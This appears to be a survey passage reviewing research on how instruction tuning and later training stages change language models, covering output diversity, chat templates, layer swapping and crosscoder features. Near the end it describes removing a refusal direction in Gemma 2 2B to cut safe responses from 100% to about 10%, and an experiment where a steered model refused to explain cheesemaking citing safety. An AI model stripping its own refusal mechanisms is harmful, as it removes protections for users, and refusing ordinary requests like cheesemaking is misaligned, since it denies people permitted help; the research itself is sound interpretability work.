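Li and Liu (2026), in *On Distinguishing Capability Elicitation from Capability Creation in Post-Training*, propose judging tuning by its effect on accessible support, the set of behaviours a model can practically produce with a limited amount of sampling, search and training. A model gives some probability to almost every text, so a probability above zero is little evidence that the model can produce a text in practice. Some behaviours appear in ordinary use, some appear only in many samples, and others require a series of unlikely steps. Under the paper's definition, training that makes the first two kinds more frequent is elicitation, and training that makes new behaviour accessible is creation. Supervised tuning can do either, depending on where the responses come from.

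Li and Liu think that many forms of instruction following belong to the easiest case. This fits Zhao and colleagues' finding that a base model did reasonably well on first requests with only suitable sampling settings. However, the definition has no standard measurement, and what counts as within a base model's reach depends on how many attempts it gets. If a base model solves a problem once in 10,000 attempts, a laboratory with a reliable checker can find the solution, but a user who asks once is unlikely to get it.

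The length of a program doesn't indicate its importance either. A line of code that swaps "yes" and "no" in a model's answers needs very few bits, but it makes every correct yes-or-no answer wrong. Tuning can do something similar. Laubrock (2026), in *Represented but misread*, compared six base models with their post-trained versions, using simple classifiers that read the models' internal activity. The classifiers separated human-written from AI-written German texts well, but the models' own answers did not and often ranked them the wrong way round. Post-training made these answers worse on average. When the models judged true and false statements that included negations, the classifiers identified the true ones almost perfectly in every model. Several base models answered badly, and post-training corrected their answers.

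For the two models with a checkpoint after each stage, Laubrock traced the change in the authorship answers to supervised tuning. The models' representation of the text stayed largely the same, as the superficial alignment hypothesis would predict, but they used it differently when answering. A small amount of data was enough to set the direction of the answers. When Laubrock added 2,000 correctly labelled authorship judgments about news texts to a set of tuning data, the model judged newspaper and textbook passages better than one tuned without them, but the same labels reversed its judgments of chat messages.

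## Loss of variety in the output

Tuning also makes a model's responses to the same request more alike. A hundred random responses to the tiramisu request from a base model may include recipes, forum posts and lists of further requests, while a hundred from a tuned model are all recipes, many of them alike. Tuning is meant to remove the lists of requests, but researchers disagree about whether it also removes responses that people would have wanted.

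### The branching factor

Yang, Li and Holtzman (2025), in *LLM Probability Concentration*, measure variety with the branching factor, the effective number of plausible next tokens per step. For a request x it is

B(x) = exp(H(Y | x) / N)

where H is the entropy of the model's distribution over whole responses Y, and N is the length of a response in tokens. A model that always chose evenly between two tokens would have an entropy of 0.69 per step and a branching factor of 2. If it chose evenly at half of its steps and was certain at the others, the average entropy would be 0.35 and the branching factor 1.41.

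These choices multiply over a response. With 12 plausible tokens per step, there are 1,728 possible paths after three steps. With 1.2 per step, there are only about 1.7, so the model will nearly always start in one of a couple of ways. Over 300 tokens, however, even 1.2 per step allows about 6 × 10²³ paths, so a tuned model can still produce many different wordings, though many of them may say the same thing.

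Yang and colleagues estimated entropy from 50 sampled responses per prompt, because summing over all possible responses is infeasible. They compared base and chat versions of Llama-2 and Llama-3 on several tasks, including exam questions, news writing, story writing and continuing strings of random tokens. They sampled at a temperature of 1 with a top-p of 0.9. Temperature divides the model's scores before softmax, so a value below 1 sharpens the distribution and 1 leaves it unchanged. A top-p of 0.9 keeps only the most likely tokens that together reach 90% of the probability.

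The base models' branching factor, the effective number of plausible next tokens at each step, was roughly two to five times that of the chat versions. At the start of some responses, tuning reduced it from about 12 to about 1.2. Tuning had a larger effect than the model's size, its generation or the amount of detail in the prompt.

The top-p setting probably enlarges the gap. If a base model splits its probability 89/11 between two tokens and the tuned model splits it 91/9, top-p keeps both tokens for the base model but only one for the tuned model. The branching factor then falls from 1.41 to 1, whereas without top-p it would fall only to 1.35. The comparison also doesn't isolate the effect of instruction tuning, because the Llama chat models went through further training stages afterward and only they received their prompts in a chat template.

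### Narrowing within a response

In both base and tuned models, the branching factor usually falls as a response gets longer, even when the prompt is a meaningless random string. To separate this narrowing from the effect of tuning, Yang and colleagues replaced the first 30 or 60 tokens of a response with random tokens and let the model continue.

The branching factor jumped where the random tokens were inserted, then generally fell again as the model added its own text. This happened in both base and tuned models, but the tuned models stayed at a lower level and narrowed again faster. The jump is unsurprising, because little can be predicted after gibberish. The later fall suggests that a model narrows its choices by conditioning on its own text, and that tuning lowers the starting level and speeds up the narrowing.

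In a more realistic test, the models received a task, a partial plan and a message from the environment. Here too, the branching factor was higher when the message contained unexpected information that disrupted the plan, such as a cart blocking a warehouse robot's corridor, than when everything was going well. The effect was smallest in the most heavily tuned models.

### Sensitivity to sampling settings

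Sampling settings should affect a model's output less when the model has few plausible next tokens. Yang and colleagues tested this on science and mathematics exam questions, first with temperature 0.6 and top-p 0.9, then with both set to 1, which samples from the full distribution.

| Model | Accuracy with strict settings | Accuracy with full sampling |
|---|---|---|
| Llama-3-70B, base | 78.0% | 63.5% |
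| Llama-3-70B, tuned | 78.5% | 75.9% |
| Llama-3.1-8B, base | 54.0% | 37.0% |
| Llama-3.1-8B, tuned | 63.0% | 50.5% |

Tuning made both the larger and the smaller model more stable. Yang and colleagues report that tuned models typically vary by less than 10%, which fits the larger model, but the smaller one lost a fifth of its accuracy.

With the strict settings, the two 70-billion-parameter models had almost equal branching factors, 1.31 for the base model and 1.28 for the tuned one. Even that gap gives the base model about a thousand times as many paths over 300 tokens. The accuracy of its single attempts also varied much more, with a standard deviation of 27.8 points against 16.4. But the tuned 8-billion-parameter model had the same branching factor as the 70-billion-parameter base model and its accuracy varied even more, so the number of paths doesn't determine how often they lead to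 different answers.

Yang and colleagues also cut off a reasoning model's responses after 25 or 200 tokens and sampled new continuations. Performance dropped, and it dropped more with the later cut. They interpret this as a sign that the model had committed to a path and that departures from it were of lower quality. A simpler explanation is that responses with the same first 200 tokens tend to share mistakes too, so a majority vote among them corrects fewer errors. *Beyond Surface Alignment* (Yang, 2026), a dissertation that includes this work, describes a similar experiment in terms of majority votes. The average accuracy of single responses shouldn't change, because a new continuation of a sampled beginning is statistically the same as an ordinary sample.

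### The share due to instruction tuning

Ai2 released its OLMo 2 models at each stage of training, so Yang and colleagues could measure the effect of each stage on story writing. In the 7-billion-parameter model, instruction tuning lowered the branching factor by 42.3% and DPO lowered it by 20.5%. In the 13-billion-parameter model, DPO had the larger effect, at 25.6% compared with 14.9% for instruction tuning. The story task has only 11 plots, so this reversal may not hold on a larger set. In a different open training pipeline, the branching factor fell from 4.05 to 2.35 with instruction tuning, then to 2.17 with either DPO or PPO, an older reinforcement learning method.

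Khoriaty, Williams-King and Feng (2026), in *I've Seen How This Goes*, confirm the result for the smaller OLMo 2 model with a different measure. A separate base model reads ten responses to the same request one after another. If the responses are alike, the earlier ones make the last one easy to predict. The score also accounts for how plausible each response is by itself, so gibberish doesn't count as variety. On 150 general requests, the average score was 0.481 for the base model, 0.329 after instruction tuning, 0.286 after DPO and 0.281 after reinforcement learning. About three-quarters of the loss came with instruction tuning. This comparison also used a chat template for the tuned models only.

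The training data may matter as much as the training stage. In *Where does output diversity collapse in post-training?*, Karouzos, Tan and Aletras (2026) tested the 7-billion-parameter Olmo 3 models on 15 tasks. They sampled 16 responses to each prompt and used a language model to measure how much the responses differed in meaning. The table gives the changes as percentages of the base model's variety.

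| Branch | Instruction tuning | DPO | Reinforcement learning | Variety left |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Think | −62 | −4 | +4 | 38 |
| Instruct | −38 | −23 | −5 | 34 |

The Think branch was trained on the written-out reasoning of just two models, while the Instruct data came from a wider range of sources. Karouzos and colleagues think the narrower data caused the Think branch's steeper early loss of variety. But the Instruct branch started from the Think branch's supervised checkpoint, so its 38% is the net result of two rounds of supervised tuning. The second round restored about 40% of the variety that the first had removed. Supervised tuning can evidently increase variety when the model has already lost much of it and the new data is broader.

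When Karouzos and colleagues made the Think branch's models answer without reasoning first, variety didn't recover, so the reasoning format itself wasn't responsible for the loss. Accuracy on school mathematics problems fell by 18%.

In *Diversity in Large Language Models under Supervised Fine-Tuning*, Klypa and Cherednichenko (2026) tuned models themselves to isolate the effect of instruction tuning, including three models that had completed only pretraining. They too found that tuning reduced variety. They suggest that the model gives too little weight to rare patterns in the tuning data and that it loses some of the range it learned in pretraining. The usual training loss contributes to both problems because it falls as the model becomes more certain of each training response.

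### Words from a smaller tuned model

Yang and colleagues think that tuning mostly steers a model towards opening words such as "Sure", after which the base model's predictions are already narrow. They tested this with a method called nudging, in which the Llama-3-70B base model wrote most of each response. Whenever its most likely next token had a low probability, the much smaller Llama-3-8B-Instruct supplied one word, and the base model continued from there.

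The smaller model contributed mostly near the beginning of the output. The branching factor of the combined output dropped quickly on general requests and more slowly on exam questions. Lin and colleagues had already found that a base model can answer fluently after a suitable opening, and here the base model's range of choices was also narrow.

The experiment is weaker evidence that tuning narrows the output in this way. Nudging replaces the base model's choice at steps where that model is uncertain, and removing the most uncertain steps would lower the average entropy almost regardless of which words were inserted. A fairer test would compare the effect of inserting the tuned model's words with that of inserting the base model's own most likely words at the same positions. If both narrowed the rest of the response equally, the assistant style would explain little of the narrowing. The small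 model had also received other training besides instruction tuning, so the experiment can't show which stage taught it those words.

### The effect of the chat template

A tuned model's output is more varied when its prompt has no chat template. In *The Price of Format*, Yun, An and colleagues (2025) gave five tuned models the same requests with and without their templates. Because the weights stayed the same, any difference had to come from the prompt. Output was more varied without the template in 41 of 45 combinations of model and task.

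One of the five models, Tulu-3-8B-SFT, had only supervised tuning. On one set of story completions, its variety score rose from 0.39 to 0.56 when the template was removed. The score for Llama-3-8B-Instruct, which had further training, rose from 0.19 to 0.38. The template can therefore reduce variety even without preference optimisation, although the model with only supervised tuning was more varied to begin with.

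Yun and colleagues also tried formats between the full template and no formatting. Replacing the special markers with meaningless ones recovered little variety. Plain labels for the user and the assistant recovered more, but still much less than removing all formatting. With the full template, entropy was lower from the first steps of the response. *What LLMs Think When You Don't Tell Them What to Think About?*, a 2026 paper, reports a similar effect across fourteen models asked for a metaphor about time. Most answers called time a river or a weaver when the models used templates, but answers without templates also called it a mirror, a currency or a shadow.

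These results mean that part of the gap in variety between base and tuned models depends on the prompt and is reversible. But some of the recovered variety may be worthless, because a tuned model without its template may go back to continuing the request as text. A measure of distance between outputs counts such failed responses as variety.

### Whether useful variety is lost

Lake, Choi and Durrett (2024) argue in *From Distributional to Overton Pluralism* that most of the apparent loss is harmless. They compared the Llama-2-7B base model with Llama-2-chat on 434 disputed yes-or-no questions and 50 open-ended requests from LIMA. The chat model's responses to the same question had more words in common than the base model's did, but on the disputed questions they were also eleven times as long.

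Lake and colleagues had GPT-4 check whether the chat model's response covered the information in five base-model responses. GPT-4 usually rated a base-model response as unhelpful if it contained something the chat model had left out. On the disputed questions, the base model's responses mostly argued for yes or for no, while the chat model's more often presented both sides. The chat model's responses were more alike because each one combined points that were spread over several base-model responses. By this account, tuning removes poor content and combines the useful content into one answer.

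When a question has several reasonable answers, one response can list them all. This works less well for requests where each response can contain only one choice, such as a request for a poem, because the response can't include the other poems the model might have written. GPT-4 is also a tuned model, and may rate the style of other tuned models as more helpful.

The loss of variety is clearest when a model is asked to choose at random. In *Base Models Beat Aligned Models at Randomness and Creativity*, West and Potts (2025) asked versions of Llama-3.1 for a random whole number from 0 to 10. The base models' answers were spread fairly evenly, while every tuned version favoured 7, and Meta's own chat version chose it most of the time. Among the tuned versions, the one with only supervised tuning had the most even spread. Seven was already the base model's most common answer, so tuning strengthened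 an existing preference. *Towards Physical Intuitions for Alignment Dynamics* (2026) reports that such preferences in a base model can predict which answer a tuned model from a different family settles on.

West and Potts also had the models play games against an opponent that knew the probability of each move the model might make. In rock-paper-scissors, the opponent chose the move that would beat the model's most likely move. In hide and seek, it searched the model's most likely hiding place. The score is the percentage of rounds the model won minus the percentage it lost. A perfectly random player would score 0 in rock-paper-scissors and about 71 in hide and seek.

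| Game and model size | Base | Supervised tuning only | All tuning stages |
|---|---|---|---|
| Rock-paper-scissors, 8B | −21.6 | −25.4 | −40.1 |
| Rock-paper-scissors, 70B | −15.0 | −21.3 | −33.6 |
| Hide and seek, 8B | 33.8 | −18.2 | −55.2 |
| Hide and seek, 70B | 51.0 | 6.2 | −33.6 |

Supervised tuning accounts for more than half of the total loss of variety in hide and seek, and for a fifth to a third of it in rock-paper-scissors. A program that needs a random number can easily get one elsewhere, but a negotiating agent that always makes the same move has a weakness.

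Human judges compared four-line poems by the 70-billion-parameter base model and two fully tuned versions. The base model wrote the most original poem on all four topics and the most pleasant on none. The judges preferred a tuned model overall on three of the four. Their preferences followed pleasantness more than originality, which suggests why training on people's preferences might reduce originality. The test was small, with five poems per model on each topic, and it didn't include the version with supervised tuning alone.

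Karouzos and colleagues tested Lake and colleagues' explanation on tasks with checkable answers by measuring variety among the correct responses only. If tuning had merely removed mistakes, these responses would be as varied as before. Among them, 83% of the loss remained on IFEval, 57% to 64% on mathematics, 38% on one programming benchmark and under 10% on another. Removing errors therefore explains nearly all of the loss on one programming benchmark but little of it on IFEval.

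In their story-writing results, a language model preferred the tuned models' stories to the base model's in more than 97% of comparisons. But the stories still lost much of their variety in meaning. The average distance between them fell from 0.54 to 0.20, even though the Think model's wording became more varied. Someone who asks for twenty stories would therefore get much the same story in different words.

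Less varied output also reduces the benefit of sampling several answers. On school mathematics problems, taking the most common of 16 answers raised the base model's accuracy by 24 points and the Think model's by 0.4. The Think model's smaller gain matters little on these problems, because it was right 93% of the time on the first attempt, compared with 56% for the base model. On TruthfulQA, whose questions invite common misconceptions, taking the most common answer made every model less accurate, because that answer was often the misconception.

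### Ways to keep more variety

One approach changes the training loss. GEM, a method from 2024, applies the usual loss to a sharpened copy of the model's distribution, as Klypa and Cherednichenko show. Suppose the model gives the training token a probability of 0.80 and one alternative 0.20. With a sharpening temperature of 0.5, the copy gives them 0.94 and 0.06. The push on the training token's score is then 0.06 instead of 0.20, so training sooner stops taking probability from the alternative. Klypa and Cherednichenko's own loss, TOFU, adds extra weight for tokens that the model still predicts poorly, so that training doesn't ignore rare patterns in the data. They report more varied output at similar quality. *SED-SFT* (2026) is more selective and discourages high confidence only at positions where several tokens are already plausible under the model.

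Another approach is to restore variety after tuning. Zhang, Wang and Soh (2026), in *Not All Layers Need Tuning*, reset a continuous block of a tuned model's layers to their pretrained weights. To choose the block, they asked for random digits or letters within a range, a task where variety and instruction-following are both easy to calculate. They picked the block that, when reset, gave the most even choices while keeping at least 90% of the tuned model's probability of a valid answer. For Llama-3.1-8B, the search took about half an hour on one GPU and selected six layers. It selected 16 in a Qwen model and 11 in a Gemma model. The resulting models gave more varied stories, answers and mathematical solutions with little loss of quality, and needed no more computation to run.

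Skipping supervised tuning keeps the most variety but produces a weaker model. In Karouzos and colleagues' tests, versions of Olmo 3 that went straight from the base model to reinforcement learning kept 93% of the base model's variety. But they solved 50% to 61% of the school mathematics problems, compared with 80% for Instruct and 93% for Think, and their stories were no better than the base model's. Yang's dissertation describes a compromise called BACO, which switches between the two models token by token, using the base model for variety and the tuned model for quality.

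## Where in the network the change sits

Resetting six layers of a tuned Llama model to their pretrained weights made its output more varied, so at least some effects of tuning depend on particular parts of the network. A language model passes every token through a stack of layers (32 in Llama-3.1-8B). At each position in the text, the model keeps a long list of numbers called its internal state. Each layer uses this state to compute an update, which is added to the state. After the last layer, the model converts the state into a score for each possible next token.

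### A small change in the weights

Base and tuned versions of a model have nearly the same weights. Wu, Yang and colleagues (2025), in *Shadow-FT*, measured the gap as

σ = (sum of |base weight − tuned weight|) / (sum of |base weight| + sum of |tuned weight|)

This ratio is zero if the two models' weights are identical and close to one if one model's weights are much larger. The average was 0.016 for Llama-3.1-8B and below 0.05 for every pair tested, with smaller values in larger models. Because the denominator counts both models, 0.016 means that the weights moved by about 3% of their typical size, as when a weight goes from 0.500 to 0.516. The tuned versions had also gone through preference training and other later stages, so the share of the change that comes from instruction tuning alone is unknown.

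A 3% change in the weights can still have a large effect, because each number that a layer computes is a sum of many terms. In Llama-3.1-8B the state has 4,096 entries. Suppose for simplicity that every entry and every weight is either 1 or −1, with random signs. Most of the terms cancel, and the sum is typically around 64. If every weight then changes by 0.032, also with random signs, the sum moves by about 2. But if each change has the same sign as the entry it multiplies, the changes add about 131, which is twice the original sum. Real updates don't match the state this perfectly, but training computes them from the states on particular texts, so they match much better than random changes would. The effects can also build up over many layers.

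A shift in the state then only has to change a few tokens. In a two-week project in the MATS research programme, Jacob and Santiago found an example in Gemma 2 2B, a Google model with 26 layers. Its chat version answered an inappropriate request with a refusal that contained the word "you". At that point the base model gave a quotation mark a probability of 0.99. When the base model continued from the quotation mark, 92% of its continuations translated the phrase in the request, as the user had asked. When it continued from "you", 71% still did. Adding a single direction, which is a list of numbers, to the base model's state at layer 13 raised the probability of "you" to 0.9.

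Wu and colleagues used the similarity of the weights to train a base model on 2,000 examples and add the resulting weight changes to the tuned version. With Qwen3-4B, the result averaged 69.4 on 19 benchmarks, compared with 68.0 for the tuned version as released and 65.7 when they trained that version directly. For Yi-6B and Falcon3-10B, the transferred changes did slightly worse than direct training. Still, a change computed in one network usually worked in the other, which suggests that the two process text in compatible ways.

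### Swapping late layers between models

If the networks are so compatible, perhaps their layers are interchangeable too. Minder, Dumas and colleagues (2025), in *Overcoming Sparsity Artifacts in Crosscoders to Interpret Chat-Tuning*, cite several studies in which fine-tuning changed mainly the late layers. Such a change might work by itself, or it might need the changes that tuning made earlier in the network. Zhou (2026), in *Same Targets, Different Computation*, tested this with a method called cross-patching:

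1. Give the base and tuned models the same prompt, without a chat template, and let each choose its most likely token at every step. Stop at the first position where they choose different tokens.
2. Split both networks at about 60% of their depth, which in Llama-3.1-8B leaves 19 early layers and 13 late ones.
3. Run the text through each model's early layers. Pass the resulting states, for every position in the text, into each model's late layers. This makes four combinations.
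4. In each combination, take the score of the tuned model's token and subtract the score of the base model's token.

Researchers call these scores logits. Raising the difference by one logit multiplies the odds of the tuned model's token against the base model's by 2.7.

Write Y(early, late) for the difference in scores. The effect of putting in the tuned late layers is then

after base early layers: Y(base, tuned) − Y(base, base)

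after tuned early layers: Y(tuned, tuned) − Y(tuned, base)

Zhou did this for five pairs of models on 600 prompts, half of them ordinary conversation and the rest about output formats and safety. On average, the tuned late layers added 0.759 logits after base early layers and 2.439 after tuned ones, which is equivalent to multiplying the odds of the tuned model's token by 2.1 and 11.5 respectively. The difference averaged 1.680 logits and was positive for every pair.

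| Model pair | Difference (logits) |
|---|---|
| Llama-3.1-8B | 1.253 |
| Qwen2.5-32B | 1.302 |
| Qwen3-4B | 1.464 |
| OLMo-2-7B | 1.847 |
| Mistral-7B | 2.534 |

Less than a third of the tuned late layers' effect remains when they follow the base model's early layers. Zhou describes this as the late change depending on earlier computation, but rearranging the same four terms shows that the tuned early layers also add 1.680 logits more when tuned late layers follow them than when the base model's late layers do. The measurement shows that the early and late changes have a larger effect together than the sum of their separate effects, but it can't show which depends on the other.

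Swapping in the tuned late layers after base early layers changed the most likely token in 48.6% of cases, but made the tuned model's token the most likely in only 22.3%, so more than half of the changes led to some other token. After tuned early layers, the figures were 52.9% and 51.3%, so nearly all the changes led to the tuned model's token.

The difference was largest, at 1.795 logits, when the split was halfway through the network, and was still 0.340 when Zhou swapped only the final layer. It also depended on the token: at randomly chosen later disagreements, it was 56% of its size at the first disagreement. The headline figure, which comes from the first disagreement, is therefore higher than is typical even where the models disagree, and they agree at most positions in a response.

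### Instruction tuning and later stages

Most of these five tuned models, certainly the OLMo 2 and Llama ones, had other training besides instruction tuning. Zhou provides better evidence about the separate stages by comparing, on 1,400 prompts, a set of models that all started from Llama-3.1-8B. The set includes Ai2's Tülu 3 model after each training stage.

| Model | Training after the base model | Difference (logits) |
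|---|---|---|
| OpenMath2 | Supervised tuning on mathematics solutions | −0.535 |
| Tülu, first stage | Instruction tuning | 0.458 |
| R1-Distill | Supervised tuning on responses from DeepSeek's R1 | 1.391 |
| Meta's Instruct version | Instruction tuning and later stages | 1.570 |
| Tülu, second stage | Instruction tuning and DPO | 1.732 |
| Tülu, final | Instruction tuning, DPO and reinforcement learning | 2.202 |

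In the Tülu series, the difference after instruction tuning alone is about a fifth of its final size, and most of the rest appears with DPO. Zhou warns against crediting each increase to the stage before it. One reason for caution is that the versions first disagree with the base model at different positions and over different pairs of tokens. Supervised tuning can also produce a large difference with no later stage, as in R1-Distill. The three models with supervised tuning alone range from −0.535 to 1.391, so the type of training doesn't determine the result.

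OpenMath2 is the clearest contrast with the chat models. On mathematics prompts, its late layers added 3.430 logits when they followed the base model's early layers and 3.275 when they followed its own. This small difference could be due to chance. The large change that supervised tuning made in the late layers worked just as well on states from a model without the mathematics tuning. Perhaps the base model's early layers already represent a mathematics problem in a way the tuned late layers can use, but the two models differ in too many respects to be sure.

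Further training alone doesn't create the dependence. Zhou also trained the Llama base model on more code or more biomedical text, without requests and responses. Both versions became almost 5% better at predicting their kind of text, but the difference stayed within 0.02 logits of zero on the general prompts. On biomedical prompts, the difference reached 0.283 logits for the biomedical version.

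### The same responses requested in two ways

Released models differ in their data, training methods and length of training. Zhou therefore ran a controlled experiment that varied only the wording of the request and kept the problems, responses and training settings the same. Every example was a short problem with an answer in one of four formats: plain text, text spelled backwards, JSON or XML (two common data formats). Zhou requested the format in ordinary words in one version of the data and with an invented code, such as ::DAX::, in the other.

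Zhou used supervised tuning with no later stage, training LoRA updates on 1,928 examples with the loss on the responses only. Zhou ran this training three times for each version on each of two base models. All the tuned models used the right format at least 99.8% of the time. The table gives the average cross-patching difference at the first token of the response.

| Base model | Ordinary words | Invented codes | Increase |
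|---|---|---|---|
| Qwen3-4B | 0.92 | 6.49 | 5.56 |
| Llama-3.1-8B | −4.86 | −0.68 | 4.18 |

The codes increased the dependence on tuned early layers in all six comparisons. This makes sense, since nothing in the base model's early layers connects DAX with a data format. The late layers could in principle have learned the whole connection, but evidently didn't. Two networks can learn the same responses but differ in how much each layer contributes to them.

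The negative values for Llama mean that the tuned late layers helped less after tuned early layers than after base ones. The tuned early layers may already have had part of the same effect. The size of the increase for Qwen also depends on the method. Zhou changed the comparison token after finding that the original rule picked matching tokens for only 2 of 468 pairs of test cases. Using only the correct token's score, the increase for Qwen falls to 2.15, with a confidence interval that almost reaches zero, while the increase for Llama is nearly unchanged at 4.13.

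How this applies to chat models is less clear. The experiment doesn't explain the positive results in the five released pairs, because requests in chat tuning data are mostly worded in ordinary language, as they were in the version of the experiment that showed less dependence. Chat template markers can't be the direct cause either, because Zhou tested the released pairs without a template, although the markers do resemble the invented codes in that a base model has to learn what they mean.

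### Forcing one token in a mathematics problem

Cross-patching measures the choice of a single token, which might not affect the answer. To test whether it does, Zhou used GSM8K, a benchmark of school mathematics problems. Where the two models first differed on a content word, Zhou forced either the tuned model's token or the base model's. The tuned model wrote the rest in both cases, and Zhou scored only the text after the forced token.

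| Tuned model | Problems | After its own token | After the base model's token |
|---|---|---|---|
| Llama-3.1-8B-Instruct | 1,120 | 74.9% | 71.7% |
| Tülu, final | 1,243 | 80.9% | 78.4% |

A single token therefore raised accuracy by 3.2 and 2.5 percentage points. Both gains are statistically significant, but their confidence intervals extend down to half a point. Both models also had further training after instruction tuning. Some of the gain may have little to do with the base model, because a model could lose accuracy after any token that isn't its own first choice. The tuned models usually recovered from the base model's token, which is consistent with Meng and colleagues needing dozens of substitutions per response.

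### Features that look new in the chat model

Cross-patching doesn't reveal what the tuned early layers contribute. To find out, researchers break internal states down into features. A feature is a direction, meaning a fixed pattern of numbers, that is active on a particular kind of text, such as requests for a summary. In 2024, researchers at Anthropic introduced the crosscoder, which learns one set of features for two models at once. Both models process the same text, and the crosscoder learns to rebuild their states at one layer:

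base state ≈ f₁b₁ + f₂b₂ + f₃b₃ + …

chat state ≈ f₁c₁ + f₂c₂ + f₃c₃ + …

Here f₁ is the first feature's strength on this text, which is the same for both models, and b₁ and c₁ are the feature's directions in the base and chat models. Only a few strengths are above zero at any token. If a feature's base direction has almost no length, the feature helps rebuild only the chat model's state, so it looks like something tuning added. Minder and colleagues call a feature chat-only if its base direction is at most a fifth as long as its chat direction.

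Early counts of chat-only features were much too high, and Minder and colleagues traced this to the training loss. The original crosscoder's loss keeps the number of active features low by adding a penalty for each feature, equal to its strength times the total length of its base and chat directions. If a feature is present but weak in the base model, this penalty can shrink its base direction to zero. The crosscoder can also split one shared feature into two. Suppose a shared feature has a strength of 2 and two directions of length 1, so its penalty is 2 × (1 + 1) = 4. A base-only feature and a chat-only feature, each with a strength of 2 and one direction of length 1, have a combined penalty of 2 + 2 = 4 and rebuild both models' states equally well. The loss is the same either way, so the crosscoder can learn the split version, which makes a shared feature look like a new chat feature.

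They used a method called BatchTopK, which replaces the penalty with a limit on the number of active features, so splitting a feature uses two places instead of one. To check the results, they measured how well each chat-only direction explains the base model's states, and counted a feature as false if the base model's share was more than 60% of the chat model's.

| Chat model | Chat-only, original method | Of these, false | Chat-only, BatchTopK | Of these, false |
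|---|---|---|---|---|
| Gemma 2 2B | 3,176 | 2,132 (67.1%) | 134 | 1 (0.7%) |
| Llama-3.1-8B | 2,442 | 1,210 (49.5%) | 97 | 13 (13.4%) |
| Llama-3.2-1B | 1,844 | 1,071 (58.1%) | 17 | 2 (11.8%) |

The 134 features are 0.2% of the 73,728 in Gemma's crosscoder. This count depends on the cut-off, so it doesn't show that tuning added exactly 134 things. Of the 3,176 features that BatchTopK ranked as most specific to the chat model, Minder and colleagues found that 2,035 passed the check at the 60% level and 301 passed at 20%. With the original method, 982 passed at 60% and 13 at 20%. BatchTopK therefore finds fewer features that look new by the length of their directions, but more that pass the check.

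Many of the remaining features correspond to things a chatbot has to detect in a request. One responds when the user states something false and another when the request lacks necessary information. A third was stronger on "When were you scared?" (57) than on "When are people scared?" (16). A feature for questions beyond the model's knowledge was active on a request for the current gold price, but not on a question about what determines it. When Minder and colleagues added the feature for harmful requests to the chat model's state, the model first refused to explain how to make cheese, citing safety, and then gave some information anyway.

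Other features work by suppressing words. Jacob and Santiago combined Gemma's base layers up to layer 13 with the chat model's later layers, much as in cross-patching, and had the hybrid continue a friendly offer to help "with any questions". It added "or concerns" in 42% of 1,000 samples. Adding one feature, found by analysing the difference between the two models' states, reduced this to 2%. They call their findings preliminary.

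### The role of the template markers

Minder and colleagues used the same kind of hybrid to test how much of the chat model's behaviour these features explain. They added features to the base model's states, ran the chat model's late layers on the result, and measured the KL divergence from the real chat model. For nine tokens near the start of the response, adding the more chat-specific half of the 3,176 features cut the divergence by 50%, and adding the other half cut it by 6%. All the features together cut it by 78% near the start and by 59% over whole responses. Over whole responses, adding the part of the state that the crosscoder could not rebuild cut the divergence slightly more than adding all the features did.

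About 40% of the chat-only features are active mainly on the chat template's markers. Minder and colleagues built a hybrid that used the chat model's states at the markers and the base model's states everywhere else. It came at least as close to the chat model as a hybrid that used the more chat-specific half of the features. The tuned early layers seem to collect information about the request at the markers, where the late layers can use it. This applies to prompts with a template, but Zhou's results show that the early layers also matter without one.

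All three chat models had preference training as well as instruction tuning, so these comparisons cannot show which stage produced a given feature. Refusal features, for example, could come from refusals in the instruction data or from later safety training.

### New features or old ones in new places

The corrected method may miss features that belong to only one model. Minder and colleagues point out that BatchTopK favours shared features, so one that improves the fit by 0.6 in each model beats one that improves it by 1.0 in a single model. In *Cross-Architecture Model Diffing with Crosscoders*, Jiralerspong and Bricken (2026) instead reserve some features for each model. On artificial data where they knew which features belonged to only one model, this found more of them, but usually more false ones too. They applied it to tuned models from different families, such as Llama and Qwen, so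 their results don't isolate the effect of tuning.

The effects of narrow tuning are especially easy to miss. Minder and colleagues' BatchTopK crosscoder found no new features in two models with specialised further training, one on medical text and the other by reinforcement learning on reasoning problems. This may reflect the method's limits rather than an absence of new features. *Delta-Crosscoder* (2026) describes a version designed for narrow tuning and reports that it found features with a causal effect in all ten test models, whereas BatchTopK found them in four.

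A crosscoder also can't distinguish a new feature from an old one that has become active on different text. In *Feature Drift*, Galichin, Korznikov and colleagues (2026) argue that tuning mostly changes where old features are active. They learned features from six base models alone and used them to rebuild the states of the chat versions, which again had later training stages. The unexplained part of the states grew by about 5% when the text changed from web pages to conversations, and by another 2% to 3% when the model changed from base to chat. It hardly grew for the Qwen2.5 models, and Galichin and colleagues attribute this to the large amount of conversation in Qwen's pretraining data.

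The base features still described the chat states at the tokens where the base and chat states differed most (about 13% to 17% of the total), but different features were active. Only 10% to 50% of the features active in either model were active in both. This would help explain how a 3% change in the weights can alter behaviour so much, since changing when a feature becomes active should take a smaller change to the weights than building a new one.

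Galichin and colleagues' most detailed example is refusal in Gemma 2 2B. Earlier work had found a single direction that controls whether a chat model refuses. They approximated this direction with the 64 base-model features that responded most to harmful requests in the chat model. Removing the approximation lowered the share of safe responses from 100% to about 10%. When they instead chose the 64 features that responded most in the base model, the share fell only to about 70%. Only five features were in both sets.

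The features that control refusal were therefore largely available before tuning. But the 64 features account for only about a quarter of the refusal direction, measured by squared length, and the rest could include something that tuning added. The chat model also received the requests in its template, while the base model received them as plain text, so the difference in format may explain part of the contrast between the two sets.

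## Requests and formats absent from the tuning data

If tuning mostly changes when a model uses features it already had, its effects could extend to requests unlike any in the tuning data. Researchers check whether they do by leaving something out of the tuning data, such as a kind of task or a subject, and then testing the tuned model on it.

### Kinds of task left out

FLAN, a 137-billion-parameter model from 2021, is an early example of this design. Wei and colleagues sorted their 62 datasets into twelve clusters by kind of task, such as translation or reading comprehension. To test one cluster, they tuned a fresh copy of the base model on the others, leaving out any that were closely related. When they tested whether the model could tell if one sentence follows from another, for example, they also left out the paraphrase data. This is stricter than leaving out single datasets, because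 two datasets in the same cluster can test nearly the same task, as two collections of film reviews do.

The base model scored near zero on most writing tasks when given FLAN's requests. When asked to translate "The dog runs" into French, it continued with "The dog runs after the cat". Wei and colleagues therefore gave it prompts in the style used for GPT-3, which look like unfinished text.

| Task left out of tuning | Base, no examples | Base, examples in the prompt | FLAN, no examples |
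|---|---|---|---|
| French to English (BLEU) | 7.2 | 34.7 | 35.5 |
| TriviaQA (recall of facts) | 18.4 | 55.1 | 55.0 |
| ANLI R1 (whether one text follows from another) | 39.6 | 39.0 | 47.7 |
| StoryCloze (choosing a story's ending) | 79.5 | 83.7 | 92.2 |
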